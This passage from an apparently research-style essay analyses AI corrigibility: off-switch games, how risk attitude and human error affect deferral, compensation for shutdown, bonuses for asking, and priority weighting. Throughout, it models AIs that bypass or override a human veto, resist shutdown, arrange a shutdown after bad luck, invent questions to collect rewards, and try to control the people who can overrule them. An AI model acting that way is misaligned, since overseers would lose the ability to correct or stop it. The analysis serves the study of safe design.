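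They acknowledge that their judgment rests on introspection. *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty* (Meissner and Pfeiffer, 2017) tested the question in a laboratory with 61 participants, mostly students in Berlin. The participants attended three sessions, the second a week after the first and the third four weeks later. In each of the last two, they spent part of 90 minutes watching YouTube and the rest moving sliders on a screen, a task chosen to be dull. Their pay did not depend on their choices, so the only thing at stake was how they would spend the time.

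A coin toss decided whether participants got 5 or 85 minutes of YouTube in the third session. They could have the toss at the end of the first session or wait until the start of the third. The early toss came with 50 minutes of YouTube in the second session, while the late toss came with between 15 and 85 minutes, depending on the question. The expected total with the early toss was 95 minutes, so someone who would give up at most 5 minutes of YouTube to hear early had a timing premium of about 5.3%.

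The average premium was 4.52%, but the median was zero. Fifty-nine percent of participants had premiums below 2%, and about 15% had premiums above 10%. Two participants would have given up more than a third of their YouTube time. Nobody strongly preferred late news. The published version, *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (2022), reports an average of around 5%.

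Meissner and Pfeiffer also estimated each participant's γ and ψ from separate choices and calculated the premium that Epstein and Zin's model predicts. For the group as a whole, γ and 1/ψ were almost identical, so the model predicts indifference between knowing early and knowing late, which fits the median premium. But individuals with higher predicted premiums did not have higher actual ones, and the relationship was slightly negative (p = 0.164). Risk aversion on its own didn't predict the premiums either.

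An earlier experiment, Brown and Kim's *Do Individuals Have Preferences Used in Macro-Finance Models?* (2013), did find a link. Most participants preferred early news and had a γ above 1/ψ, as the model requires, and those predicted by the model to prefer early news were 20–50% more likely to choose it. Meissner and Pfeiffer object that experiments with monetary payments can't isolate a timing attitude, because knowing about money early helps people plan. Their own evidence is also limited, since it comes from 61 people and a wait of five weeks, and errors in estimating γ and ψ would make any real relationship look weaker. Still, it suggests that a person's risk attitude is a poor predictor of how much they want early news, so an assistant shouldn't infer one from the other.

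### Avoiding the question

A timing attitude can weaken the argument that an AI will defer in the off-switch game whatever its risk attitude. That argument requires the AI to respect dominance, and an agent that gives something up to change when it learns something does not. With γ = 5 and ψ = 1.5, the budget assistant would accept 5% less spending in both years to hear the result of the coin flip early, which leaves the user with less however the coin lands.

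An assistant that prefers late news may avoid asking. For example, the assistant with γ = 5 and ψ = 0.1 might be able to make a booking that leaves the user with either 150 or 50 to spend next year, at even odds. If it books now, it won't learn the outcome until next year. The user already knows the outcome, so if the assistant asks her, she will veto a bad booking and have 50.5 instead of 50. Asking is free, reliable and never worse for her. But the assistant values asking at 63.8 and booking without asking at 64.0, because asking brings the news forward, so it books without asking.

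The effect is small here. If the veto saved her 1 instead of 0.5, asking would be worth 64.4 and the assistant would ask. A designer could also remove the problem without changing γ or ψ, by letting the user's veto take effect but hiding it from the assistant until next year. The assistant would then give her the choice without learning anything early, so its timing attitude would give it no reason to avoid asking her.

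## What if the human can be wrong or knows less than the AI?

Rob could ask Alice at every level of risk aversion because her answers were always right. Real people make mistakes, and they often know less about an AI's plan than the AI does. Most of this section tests whether deferral is still risk-invariant in these cases. Figures without a named source are new calculations.

### A veto takes away an option

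Neth returns to the version of the hotel example in which Rob believes all values of U between −10 and 90 are equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40. This time, Alice gives the wrong answer with a small probability ε, whether the right answer is yes or no. A bad phone line might turn her "yes" into a "no". Neth thinks other causes would be harder to fix, such as people lying about what they want, even to themselves.

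If the hotel is worth 60 to Alice but she would say no by mistake, booking gives her 60 and asking gives her nothing. Asking no longer dominates booking, so the argument that covered every risk attitude fails.

Good's theorem on free information doesn't fill the gap. It assumes that the agent can still choose from all its original options after getting the information, but an agent that has handed the choice to the human can't book after a "no".

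When Alice is wrong 2% of the time, learning first is worth more to a risk-neutral Rob than ceding the choice. Ceding the choice is worth 39.7, less than the 40 from booking. Learning first is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. Booking is worth 2.8 on average even after a "no", when there is an 84% chance that she doesn't want the hotel, because a wrong booking loses only 5 on average and a right one gains 45. A Rob that only learns first is therefore willing to hear Alice's answer, but it will overrule her if she says no.

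### How many mistakes will Rob tolerate?

For a risk-neutral Rob, ceding the choice is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 when ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, which is Neth's result. At the same error rate, a Rob that learns first starts to overrule her.

The calculation extends to agents with other risk attitudes. Let D be the expected utility that Alice saves by vetoing every bad booking, and F the expected utility that she would lose by vetoing every good one. Ceding the choice beats booking if (1 − ε)D is greater than εF, and it beats doing nothing if (1 − ε)F is greater than εD. The highest error rate that Rob tolerates is therefore

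ε* = min(D, F) / (D + F)

With CARA utility, it takes these values:

| α | Highest error rate Rob tolerates | What Rob does above that rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 (risk-seeking) | 0.6% | Books |
| Near 0 | 1.2% | Books |
| 0.02 | 2.2% | Books |
| 0.05 | 4.1% | Books |
| 0.1 | 8.2% | Books |
| 0.3 | 38% | Books |
| 0.5 | 24% | Does nothing |
| 1 | 0.4% | Does nothing |

If Alice is wrong 3% of the time, Rob acts without asking her at α = 0.02 but asks her at α = 0.05, so whether it defers depends on its risk attitude. Buchak's rule also affects deferral, since an agent that squares probabilities tolerates an error rate of about 2.0%.

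Up to a point, a more cautious Rob tolerates more mistakes from Alice, because the possible loss of 10 weighs more heavily against the possible gain of 90. The error rate it tolerates peaks at 50% when α is about 0.36. Rob is then indifferent between booking and doing nothing, so it will defer to anyone who is right more than half the time. At higher values of α, Rob would do nothing if it didn't ask, so asking adds the risk that Alice approves a bad hotel. The largest loss Rob would accept in order to ask rises and falls in the same way.

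Rob's deferral can be adjusted to some extent here without changing α. For example, a clearer confirmation screen might cut Alice's error rate from 3% to 1%. If Rob knew this, it would start to ask her even if it were risk-neutral.

### Which mistakes matter?

The only mistake by Alice that gives Rob a reason to bypass her is vetoing a good booking. If she never does that but sometimes approves a bad one, asking her is at least as good as booking without her in every state, so Rob won't prefer to bypass her under any risk attitude that respects dominance. If she sometimes vetoes a good booking but never approves a bad one, asking is at least as good as doing nothing in every state, but Rob may prefer to book without her.

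The size of the mistakes matters too. *The Off-Switch Game* models a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. She approves an action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 6.6, she vetoes a hotel worth 10 to her about 18% of the time, but one worth 45 only about 0.1% of the time. She gives the wrong answer in about 8% of all cases in Neth's example, and a risk-neutral Rob still just prefers to ask her. It would tolerate only 1.2% from someone whose mistakes had nothing to do with the stakes. A raw error rate therefore says little about whether an AI should accept someone's veto.

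If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overrides came at random. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and the human's choices follow U more closely. The robot defers if the first term is larger than the second.

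A robot that is certain of U has a σ of zero, so it defers only to a perfectly rational human. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. All these results concern average payoffs, so they apply to a risk-neutral robot.

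### Robots with the wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), by members of the same Berkeley group, compares two robots that receive a series of orders. One follows every order. The other uses the orders to estimate what the human wants and acts on its estimate, so it learns from an order before acting but doesn't have to follow it. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, disobeying sometimes serves the human better, and the potential gain grows as her orders get worse.

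This assumes the robot has the right model of the human. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues left some of the features the human cared about out of the robot's model, as if a booking assistant had no concept of noise. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and the human could have done better with a robot that followed every order. When they instead added irrelevant features, the robot became more obedient and still outperformed the fully obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models with too many features rather than too few.

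They also suggest a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking how often its model would have led it to follow an order if that order were its only evidence. If this happens too rarely, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. With this test, the robot did better when its model was missing features and no worse when it wasn't.

A coding error can do more damage. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is always worth 1. The robot with the error evaluates the −50 as 54, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders and ignores an instruction to shut down.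 The error and the −50 outcome occur together 5% of the time, giving the human an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than she can gain in the remaining cases.

Making this robot more risk-averse wouldn't help. It believes the risky action yields 2 or 54, the safe one yields 1, and shutting down yields 0. Disobeying now dominates shutting down, so the robot refuses to shut down at every α.

If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown instructions, the human can order the safe action and then shut down the robot if it disobeys. This is worth 0.9 to her on average, unless the robot finds a way to avoid situations where she can use the shutdown button. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on something designers can check, such as one small module, rather than on an error-free reward function and prior.

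A robot can be overconfident even when its code is correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one stage, the shape she wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape could take one at the side or on top. If the robot starts out 30% sure of her shape, seeing her place the side block raises this to only 46%, so it builds the wrong shape. No move she could have made at that stage would have prevented this. The same happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape. They propose a robot that assumes people choose their moves partly to inform it. For a certain class of tasks, they prove that the human can then correct it in one move, whatever it believed at the start.

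Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, expect human error to grow as AI systems propose longer plans, because long plans are harder to evaluate. Asking about one small step at a time would help, but the many extra questions would take up the human's attention. They also consider an AI that will have 99 more chances to act after its first proposal. If the human tells it to shut down because that proposal was bad, it may prefer to stay on and propose something else. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "yes" or "shut down" removes this incentive.

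One commenter on their post argues that irrationality is a smaller problem than modeling it wrongly. An AI that knew exactly how Alice errs could still learn what she wants from her answers. This seems right about learning, but such an AI might still override her veto, as Rob did at an error rate of 2%.

### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

A perfectly rational human can also lack information that the AI has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) give each side private information and assume that both want the same outcome.

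In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has written legacy code or modern code, and only it knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
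| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. For a user with version 1.0, running the code has an average payoff of −1, so the user refuses. For a user with version 2.0, the average is 2, so the user agrees. The user and the assistant therefore get 1 on average.

They can get 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A user who receives a question then knows that the code is modern, so she refuses if she has version 1.0 and agrees if she has version 2.0.

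Risk aversion doesn't make the assistant ask about both kinds of code, because the better policy yields 3 rather than 0 when version 1.0 is paired with legacy code, and the same payoff as always asking in every other case. If the human and the assistant share CARA preferences, the assistant never asks about legacy code. It cancels the code when α is above about 0.61, to avoid the possible loss of 1, and runs it when α is lower.

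Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. If the human knows nothing relevant that the AI doesn't, the AI never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving either side more information never lowers the best payoff they can reach together, but it can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks about both types of code when the user sees only the first digit of her version number. When she sees the full number, it asks about only one type, and their average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

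Garber and colleagues prove that letting the AI say more can also reduce deference when the AI can send only a limited number of messages. In a new example, Rob has found a hotel in the city, at the beach or halfway between, and Alice knows whether her trip is for business, is a vacation or has been canceled. Neither knows what the other knows, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The halfway hotel charges only a small cancellation fee.

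| | Business | Vacation | Canceled |
|---|---|---|---|
| City hotel | 6 | −3 | −20 |
| Beach hotel | −3 | 6 | −20 |
| Halfway hotel | 4 | 4 | −2 |

If Rob can ask only "Shall I book it?", its best policy is to ask about every hotel. Alice agrees unless her trip is off, and the average payoff is 1.56. If Rob can add one word, "city" or "beach", its best policy is to use these words only for the hotels they describe and to book the halfway hotel without asking, which raises the average to 2. Calling the halfway hotel "city" would make the word less useful to Alice and lower the average to 1.89. With a third word, Rob could ask about every hotel again and the average would be 2.22.

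Risk attitude affects whether Rob asks in this example. If Rob and Alice have α above about 0.24, Rob asks about the halfway hotel even with only two words, because the possible cancellation fee counts for more.

Some people don't work out what a question implies. Garber and colleagues find that giving them more information can lower the payoff they and the AI get, so an AI might have an incentive to keep them less informed.

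Tong shows the harm this can do with the warehouse robot that has spotted a broken shelf bracket. Asking was worthwhile earlier because the operator treated the question as a warning. Suppose instead that she doesn't, and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. She expects the grasp to be worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. Her expected value for the grasp is 49, so she would approve it. The robot foresees this, so it avoids the penalty of 100 for asking and carries out the grasp, which brings the stack down.

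The operator would stop the grasp only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%. If she and the robot both understood that it asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop the grasp whenever it asked, whatever she had believed before. This understanding is worth 96 on average across safe and hazardous shelves. Without this understanding, the operator may learn from accidents, or the robot can ask and accept her approval once so that she takes its next question seriously. Tong does not determine the best mix of the two.

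The operator's own risk attitude also affects whether the robot asks. If she has CARA utility with α = 0.0005, she would stop the grasp if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 26%. At 30%, she would say no if asked, which gives the robot a reason to ask.

### Should an AI that knows better defer?

A referee of Neth's paper objected that an AI shouldn't always defer if it may misunderstand what people want. Milli and colleagues take a similar view about the long run, but they want robots to err on the side of obedience for now. For example, a self-driving car should hand control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who accidentally switches it to manual.

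Neth accepts that Rob acts rationally when it bypasses Alice. To an outsider, Rob's reasoning looks fine if its prior is reasonable but can look terrible if its prior is strange. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth imagines Rob considering a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob is confident enough in the plan and doubts people's answers enough, it goes ahead without asking them.

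A designer could try to avoid this by making Rob certain that people never give misleading answers. Neth replies that such an AI would be bad at many real tasks that require an accurate view of people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Garber and colleagues give another reason to care about deference even when bypassing the human gives the highest payoff. The payoff function may leave out some of what the human wants, so an AI that maximizes it may act against her wishes.

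The hotel figures support Neth's point about the prior. If Rob's range for U runs from −40 to 60, a risk-neutral Rob tolerates an error rate of about 31%, compared with 1.2% for the range from −10 to 90. With a range from −1 to 99, he bypasses Alice once she errs more than about once in 10,000 answers, and raising α to 0.1 increases that threshold to only about six in 10,000. In this example, correcting an overconfident AI's prior would increase its willingness to defer more than making it moderately risk-averse would.

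## Can deference be added to an AI's goals as a separate part?

Rob's willingness to accept a veto depended on how often it expected Alice to be wrong and how sure it was about the hotel. A designer who doesn't want deference to depend on such estimates could write deference into the AI's goals. The main proposals are to compensate an AI for shutdown, reward it for asking, or rank deference above all its other aims. This section covers whether each proposal makes deference risk-invariant, separately adjustable or both. Figures without a named source are new calculations.

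### Compensation for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard who is ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that wanted to survive would start by seizing the detonator. If it valued its own destruction exactly as much as the success of its plan, it would have no reason to seize the detonator, so the guard could still stop it.

Armstrong's method changes the AI's utility function u only in worlds where a chosen event happens, such as the explosion. In those worlds, the AI uses

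v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Here U(E₁) is the expected utility if the event happens and U(E₀) is the expected utility if it doesn't, given the same history up to that point. The AI therefore expects the same utility either way. The designer can make this change without understanding u.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a shutdown button. They want an agent to meet five requirements:

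1. It shuts down when the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to get right. If the reward is too low, the agent will pay to keep the programmers away from the button. If it is too high, the agent may do harm on purpose so that they press it. Soares and colleagues therefore let the reward vary with the agent's first action, a. The agent's utility is U_N, its normal goal, if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it is U_S + f(a), where U_S rewards shutting down and

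f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

They prove that this agent won't give up any amount of U_N, however small, to change the chance of a press.

### Compensation and risk attitude

If the designer balances expected reward instead of expected utility, the agent can still prefer to cause or prevent shutdown. Suppose an agent gets a sure 100 if it keeps running, and an even chance of 0 or 200, including compensation, if it is shut down. The expected reward is 100 in both cases. But a CARA agent with α = 0.01 values shutdown at only 56.6, so it would give up as much as 43.4 to prevent it. A risk-seeking agent with α = −0.01 values shutdown at 143.4 and would give up as much as 43.4 to bring it about.

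Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define compensation in terms of expected reward. In their example, a robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If it maximizes its total reward, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. Compensation applied when the robot changes jobs cancels this gain, so it goes back to judging people's ages. This works for the agents they consider, which maximize expected reward, but could fail if a designer later made the robot risk-averse.

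The formulas in Armstrong's 2010 paper and in *Corrigibility* balance expected utility, so they work for expected-utility agents at any α, but the compensation has to change with α. In the example above, adding 43.4 to both shutdown outcomes makes the agent with α = 0.01 indifferent. If the designer then raises α to 0.05 without changing the compensation, the agent values shutdown at 57.2 and resists it again. Non-resistance is therefore risk-invariant only if the designer recalculates the compensation whenever α changes. It is also separately adjustable, since the designer can add to f or subtract from it, but any departure from exact balance gives the agent a reason to seek or avoid shutdown.

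An agent that follows Buchak's rule can value shutdown and staying on equally and still care about the chance of shutdown. Suppose staying on gives it an even chance of 0 or 200, which it values at 50 because it squares probabilities. The designer offers a sure 50 for shutdown. The agent is now indifferent between certain shutdown and no shutdown, but it values an even chance of shutdown at only 37.5. It would give up as much as 12.5 to rule shutdown out.

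The designer could fix this by tossing a coin after a shutdown and paying 0 or 200. The agent would then face the same gamble however likely shutdown was. Any agent that cares only about the probabilities of its payoffs would therefore be indifferent, and the designer wouldn't need to know α. Neither Armstrong nor Soares and colleagues proposed this variant. The designer would have to estimate every amount the agent might have earned and how likely each was, which is harder than estimating an average.

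### What an indifferent agent neglects

An indifferent agent doesn't resist shutdown, but it has no reason to help with it. Soares and colleagues prove that, until the agent sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that is sure they won't. In their example, it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop on command would take a little extra effort, which the agent won't make. If the machines would cause a disaster by continuing to run after a shutdown, the compensation grows to cover that loss too.

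The agent may also use the button to escape bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, it expects 5 on average. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only on heads, so the compensation for a press is 10, and the agent expects 10 whichever way the coin lands. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent unable to reach its button might commit itself to destructive acts after bad luck, so that the programmers press the button.

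Risk aversion makes this worse, because the compensation works like insurance. A risk-neutral agent would give up as much as 5 to have the arm, and a risk-averse agent with α = 0.1 would give up as much as 6.2. So an agent's risk attitude affects its interest in arranging a shutdown after bad luck, even when it doesn't affect the agent's indifference to an ordinary shutdown.

Other versions have different faults. In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Armstrong adapted his idea for agents that change their utility functions. According to Soares and colleagues, his version avoids the problem with the machines but makes agents behave as if they had false beliefs, so they take bad gambles. Carey considers a naive version that calculates the compensation only after the AI reaches a state where someone could press the button. An AI might still avoid that state, so whether the method works depends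 on whether avoiding it would lower the AI's utility.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that an agent could delete their compensatory correction without changing its expected reward. They suggest making the correction slightly too generous, so that the agent would lose expected reward by deleting it. In a 2010 paper, Armstrong raises a similar worry about an AI that rewrites its own code, and recommends keeping the correction in one central place where people can check it.

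### A bonus for asking

Compensation gives Rob no reason to message Alice. A bonus for asking does. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 5% of the time in the example where the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her. A risk-neutral Rob values booking at 40 and ceding the choice to her at 38.45, so a bonus of just over 1.55 makes it ask. The amount depends on α:

| α | Bonus needed to make Rob ask |
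|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.55 |
| 0.02 | 1.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | None |
| 1 | 2.41 |

At α = 1, Rob would otherwise do nothing, and the bonus has to make up for the risk that Alice approves a bad hotel by mistake.

With a bonus of 1, Rob asks at α = 0.05 and α = 0.1 but not at the other values in the table. Rob's deferral is separately adjustable, because the designer can change the bonus without changing α, but it isn't risk-invariant.

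A large enough bonus makes Rob ask at every α. In this example, 10 is enough, because it covers the largest loss a mistaken approval can cause, and mistaken vetoes are rare. With that bonus, asking gives Rob at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff as booking or doing nothing, so Rob also asks under Buchak's rule. If Rob had no idea how often Alice was wrong, the designer might have to offer as much as 90, the largest loss a mistaken veto can cause.

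A large bonus is a problem because Rob will look for things to ask. It could send Alice separate questions about the room, the breakfast and the pillows, and collect 10 for each. If each question annoys her by 2 and Rob subtracts this from the bonus, it still gains 8 per question. Harmless questions carry no risk, so Rob likes them at every α.

Penalizing Rob for booking without approval avoids rewarding pointless questions. A penalty of 1.55 has the same effect as the bonus on a risk-neutral Rob's choice between booking and asking. It wouldn't help at α = 1, where Rob would still do nothing.

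Soares and colleagues object to penalties for bad behavior in general, because an agent that stands to gain from deceiving its programmers will look for forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. The objection seems strongest for a very capable agent with goals very different from its user's. It has less force for a booking assistant when the designer can see every purchase.

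### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) develops the penalty approach for an AI that makes many decisions in a row. At each step, an already trained AI proposes an action. A control layer around it chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", while the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the AI down only if the AI asks and the human oversees at the same step. The game penalizes both asking and safety violations.

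The main theorem covers games in which, whenever either side gains by changing its own behavior, a single shared quantity rises by the same amount. In these games, if asking is also a burden, the human is no worse off whenever the AI benefits from acting alone more often. A second theorem covers an AI and a human who share one reward. Of the safe ways they can behave, one needs the least oversight, and neither can do better by switching from it to another safe behavior. Under a mild condition, a large enough penalty for violations leads to the same solution.

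The first test of the idea used a grid world where lava had appeared after the AI's training. The human knew nothing about the task and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. The AI learned to ask near the lava, the human learned to oversee there, and the pair finished the task without a violation. The main test used simulated office and household tools, with risks such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. One 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI and another played the human. Training reduced safety violations, but because a model played the human, the test doesn't show how well real people would learn that role.

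The theorems concern average rewards, so how large the penalty must be depends on the AI's risk attitude. Suppose asking lowers reward by 1 and prevents any violation, while acting without asking has a 2% chance of causing one. A risk-neutral AI asks when the penalty for a violation is above 50, while a risk-averse AI with α = 0.05 asks when it is above about 25. Deferral can again be adjusted separately, but whether a given penalty makes the AI defer still depends on its risk attitude.

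### Putting deference first

A designer can avoid setting the exact size of a bonus by making it larger than everything else the agent cares about. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, divides an agent's utility into five parts, or "heads":

| Part | Score |
|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
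| Switch access | 0 if the human's ability to switch it off is unchanged, otherwise as low as −1 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if all its messages are true, otherwise −1 |
| Low impact | 0 if its move leaves a range of other objectives as achievable as before, otherwise as low as −1 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B |

The agent multiplies each score by a weight, from w₁ for deference to w₅ for the task, and maximizes the total. Each weight is larger than the next, and they must also satisfy

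w₁ > w₃ + ½w₄ + Bw₅

w₃ > ½w₄ + Bw₅

w₄ > 2Bw₅/|c|

where c is a negative low-impact score for a step the agent should avoid. Waiting instead of acting gains the agent 2w₁. It can lose at most 2w₃ on truthfulness, w₄ on low impact and 2Bw₅ on the task, and the first condition makes the gain larger than these losses combined.

In the hotel example, B is 90. If c is −1, the weights 363, 200, 182, 181 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. On the deference part alone, waiting then earns Rob 726 more than acting does, compared with the bonus of 1.55 that a risk-neutral Rob needed.

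Nayebi proves that, in a single round, such an agent always waits when it can, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps. Waiting gives a higher total than acting in every possible state, so the dominance argument from the off-switch game applies again, and the agent will prefer waiting whatever its risk attitude.

If the designer applies the CARA formula to the task score, the result must still lie between −B and B. At α = 1, a loss of 10 has a utility of about −22,000, so the designer would have to rescale the task score or increase the other weights.

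A designer can barely adjust deferral under this design. Raising w₁ changes nothing because the agent already waits every time, and lowering it far enough turns it back into an ordinary bonus. The designer could still choose which actions allow waiting, for example only purchases above a certain price.

### What the guarantees leave open

An agent that always waits will accept vetoes from people who are often wrong. If Alice answered at random, asking her would be worth 20 to her and booking without asking would be worth 40, but Rob would still ask. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, such an agent would ask about both kinds of code, although asking about only one kind does better. Nayebi considers it an advantage that the agent waits regardless of what it and the human each know, and this may be an advantage for safety. He also proves that an agent can meet the corrigibility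 requirements and still leave people worse off on average. To show that his agent benefits people, he assumes that the human vetoes every action with a negative expected effect and that shutting down at the start does no harm.

The results for many rounds are weaker than they look. Nayebi bounds the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, even if it has learned its scores imperfectly. The bound requires three safety margins to be larger than

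2Mγ/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and M = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + Bw₅. The third margin is less than w₄, so w₂, w₃ and w₄ must all be above this threshold. The first margin then forces w₁ above twice the threshold. M must therefore be more than five times the threshold, which is possible only if γ is below 1/11.

An agent with such a low γ values the next round less than a tenth as much as the current one. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights when γ is close to 1, but this can't satisfy the condition because larger weights also raise M. The condition for benefiting people over many rounds is just as demanding, since it can hold only if the agent makes no errors and always achieves the highest possible task score.

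The agent earns the deference reward in every round. If a shutdown ends these rewards, as the definitions seem to imply, a patient agent has a reason to prefer proposals that keep it running. It may also try to prolong the game, much as Rob invented questions to collect its bonus.

Nayebi also proves that if an attacker alters the agent, no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program could also decide whether any given computer program eventually stops, which is impossible. But checking a limited number of steps is feasible. The workshop version of Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in February 2026, adds a penalty for changing the agent's own values.

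### Is strict priority a risk attitude?

One might object that putting deference first is an extreme attitude to risk, because the agent will give up almost anything to avoid a small chance of failing to defer. If so, a designer who puts deference first also sets the agent's risk attitude.

With finite weights, the objection rests on a confusion between how bad an outcome is and how the agent treats its probability. Suppose a software fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making Rob book without asking, which Rob counts as a loss of 726. Running a check means a loss of 0.5, but it would cut this chance to 1 in 10,000. That reduction is worth 0.65 to Rob, so Rob runs the check. A second check would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000, but this is worth only 0.07, so Rob skips it. Rob cares a great deal about deferring, but it is risk-neutral about the probability of failure, and its choices between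 gambles on hotels don't change.

The objection is stronger if deference has absolute priority, which no finite weights can express. Rob would then run every check available, however small the remaining chance of a fault. No improvement in the hotel could make up for a one-in-a-billion chance of failing to defer, so a gamble that included such a chance would have no certainty equivalent in terms of hotels. Soares and colleagues similarly warn that agents that must preserve their shutdown behavior "at all costs" might spend valuable resources verifying it again and again.

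Where the designer applies risk aversion also matters. If Rob applies the CARA formula with α = 0.01 to its weighted total, the second check is worth about 12 and Rob runs it. Rob asks Alice at every α, but α affects how much effort Rob puts into making sure it will keep asking.

### Separating caution from non-resistance

Five requirements may be too many for one mechanism. *Simplifying Corrigibility*, a post on an AI alignment forum, argues that only the second, not resisting shutdown, is "anti-natural", meaning that a designer can't easily express it as a ranking of final outcomes. According to the post, the others either concern usefulness or follow once the agent doesn't resist shutdown. It treats the fourth requirement, about building other agents, as a matter of caution, because creating an unstoppable successor, like starting a nuclear war, is a drastic mistake that nobody can undo.

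Designers can put caution into the normal goal by making the agent prefer outcomes that are reversible and close to the starting point. This would help with the building site. An indifferent agent acts as if nobody will press the button, but if its normal goal counts unstoppable machines as bad in themselves, it still has a reason to make its machines stoppable. That reason can be outweighed, though. If the goal subtracts 5 points for an unstoppable machine, the agent will still build one when doing so gains it 6 points elsewhere.

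Caution in this sense is a preference about outcomes, not a high α. If the designer can measure reversibility, she can make the agent more cautious without changing α. But α will still affect how large a chance of irreversible harm the agent accepts, so its caution isn't risk-invariant.

A reader of the post asked how anyone could tell from the state of the universe in 100 years whether an AI had manipulated him in 2032. The author conceded that the tools for making an AI prefer low-impact, reversible actions don't exist yet. In the post, the author also calls utility indifference a fragile, knife-edge solution and sees it mainly as a sign that non-resistance is achievable.

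### Would the AI work around the veto?

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, gives a reason to doubt that good goals are enough. He considers agents that treat their goals as settled. They see nothing to learn from an override, either about the goal or about their own mistakes, so a human veto can only get in their way. Clark shows that if being overridden carries an expected loss for such an agent, reducing the chance of a veto has positive value whatever the shape of the agent's utility curve.

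This reverses the dominance argument from the off-switch game. Suppose an agent gets 100 if nobody overrides it and 0 if somebody does, and the chance of an override is 10%. Removing the veto guarantees it 100, which is at least as good in every state. A risk-neutral agent would give up as much as 10 to remove the veto, an agent with α = 0.01 as much as 15.9, and one with α = 0.05 as much as 55.1. The agent prefers to remove the veto whatever its risk attitude, but in this example greater risk aversion strengthens that preference and makes the agent resist more.

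An AI with the benevolent goal of making people well off won't kill them, but it may still try to control the few who can overrule it. Suppose 1,000 people hold the veto over a system that serves a million. Even if controlling them destroyed all their welfare, total welfare would fall by only 0.1%. Under Clark's assumptions, controlling them is worthwhile if it recovers more than 0.1% of the goal's maximum value. He admits that he stipulates one of these assumptions without evidence, namely that the goal's maximum value equals the population's total welfare. He also grants that the prevalence of agents with settled goals is disputed, and that he has identified an incentive rather than predicted what AIs will do.

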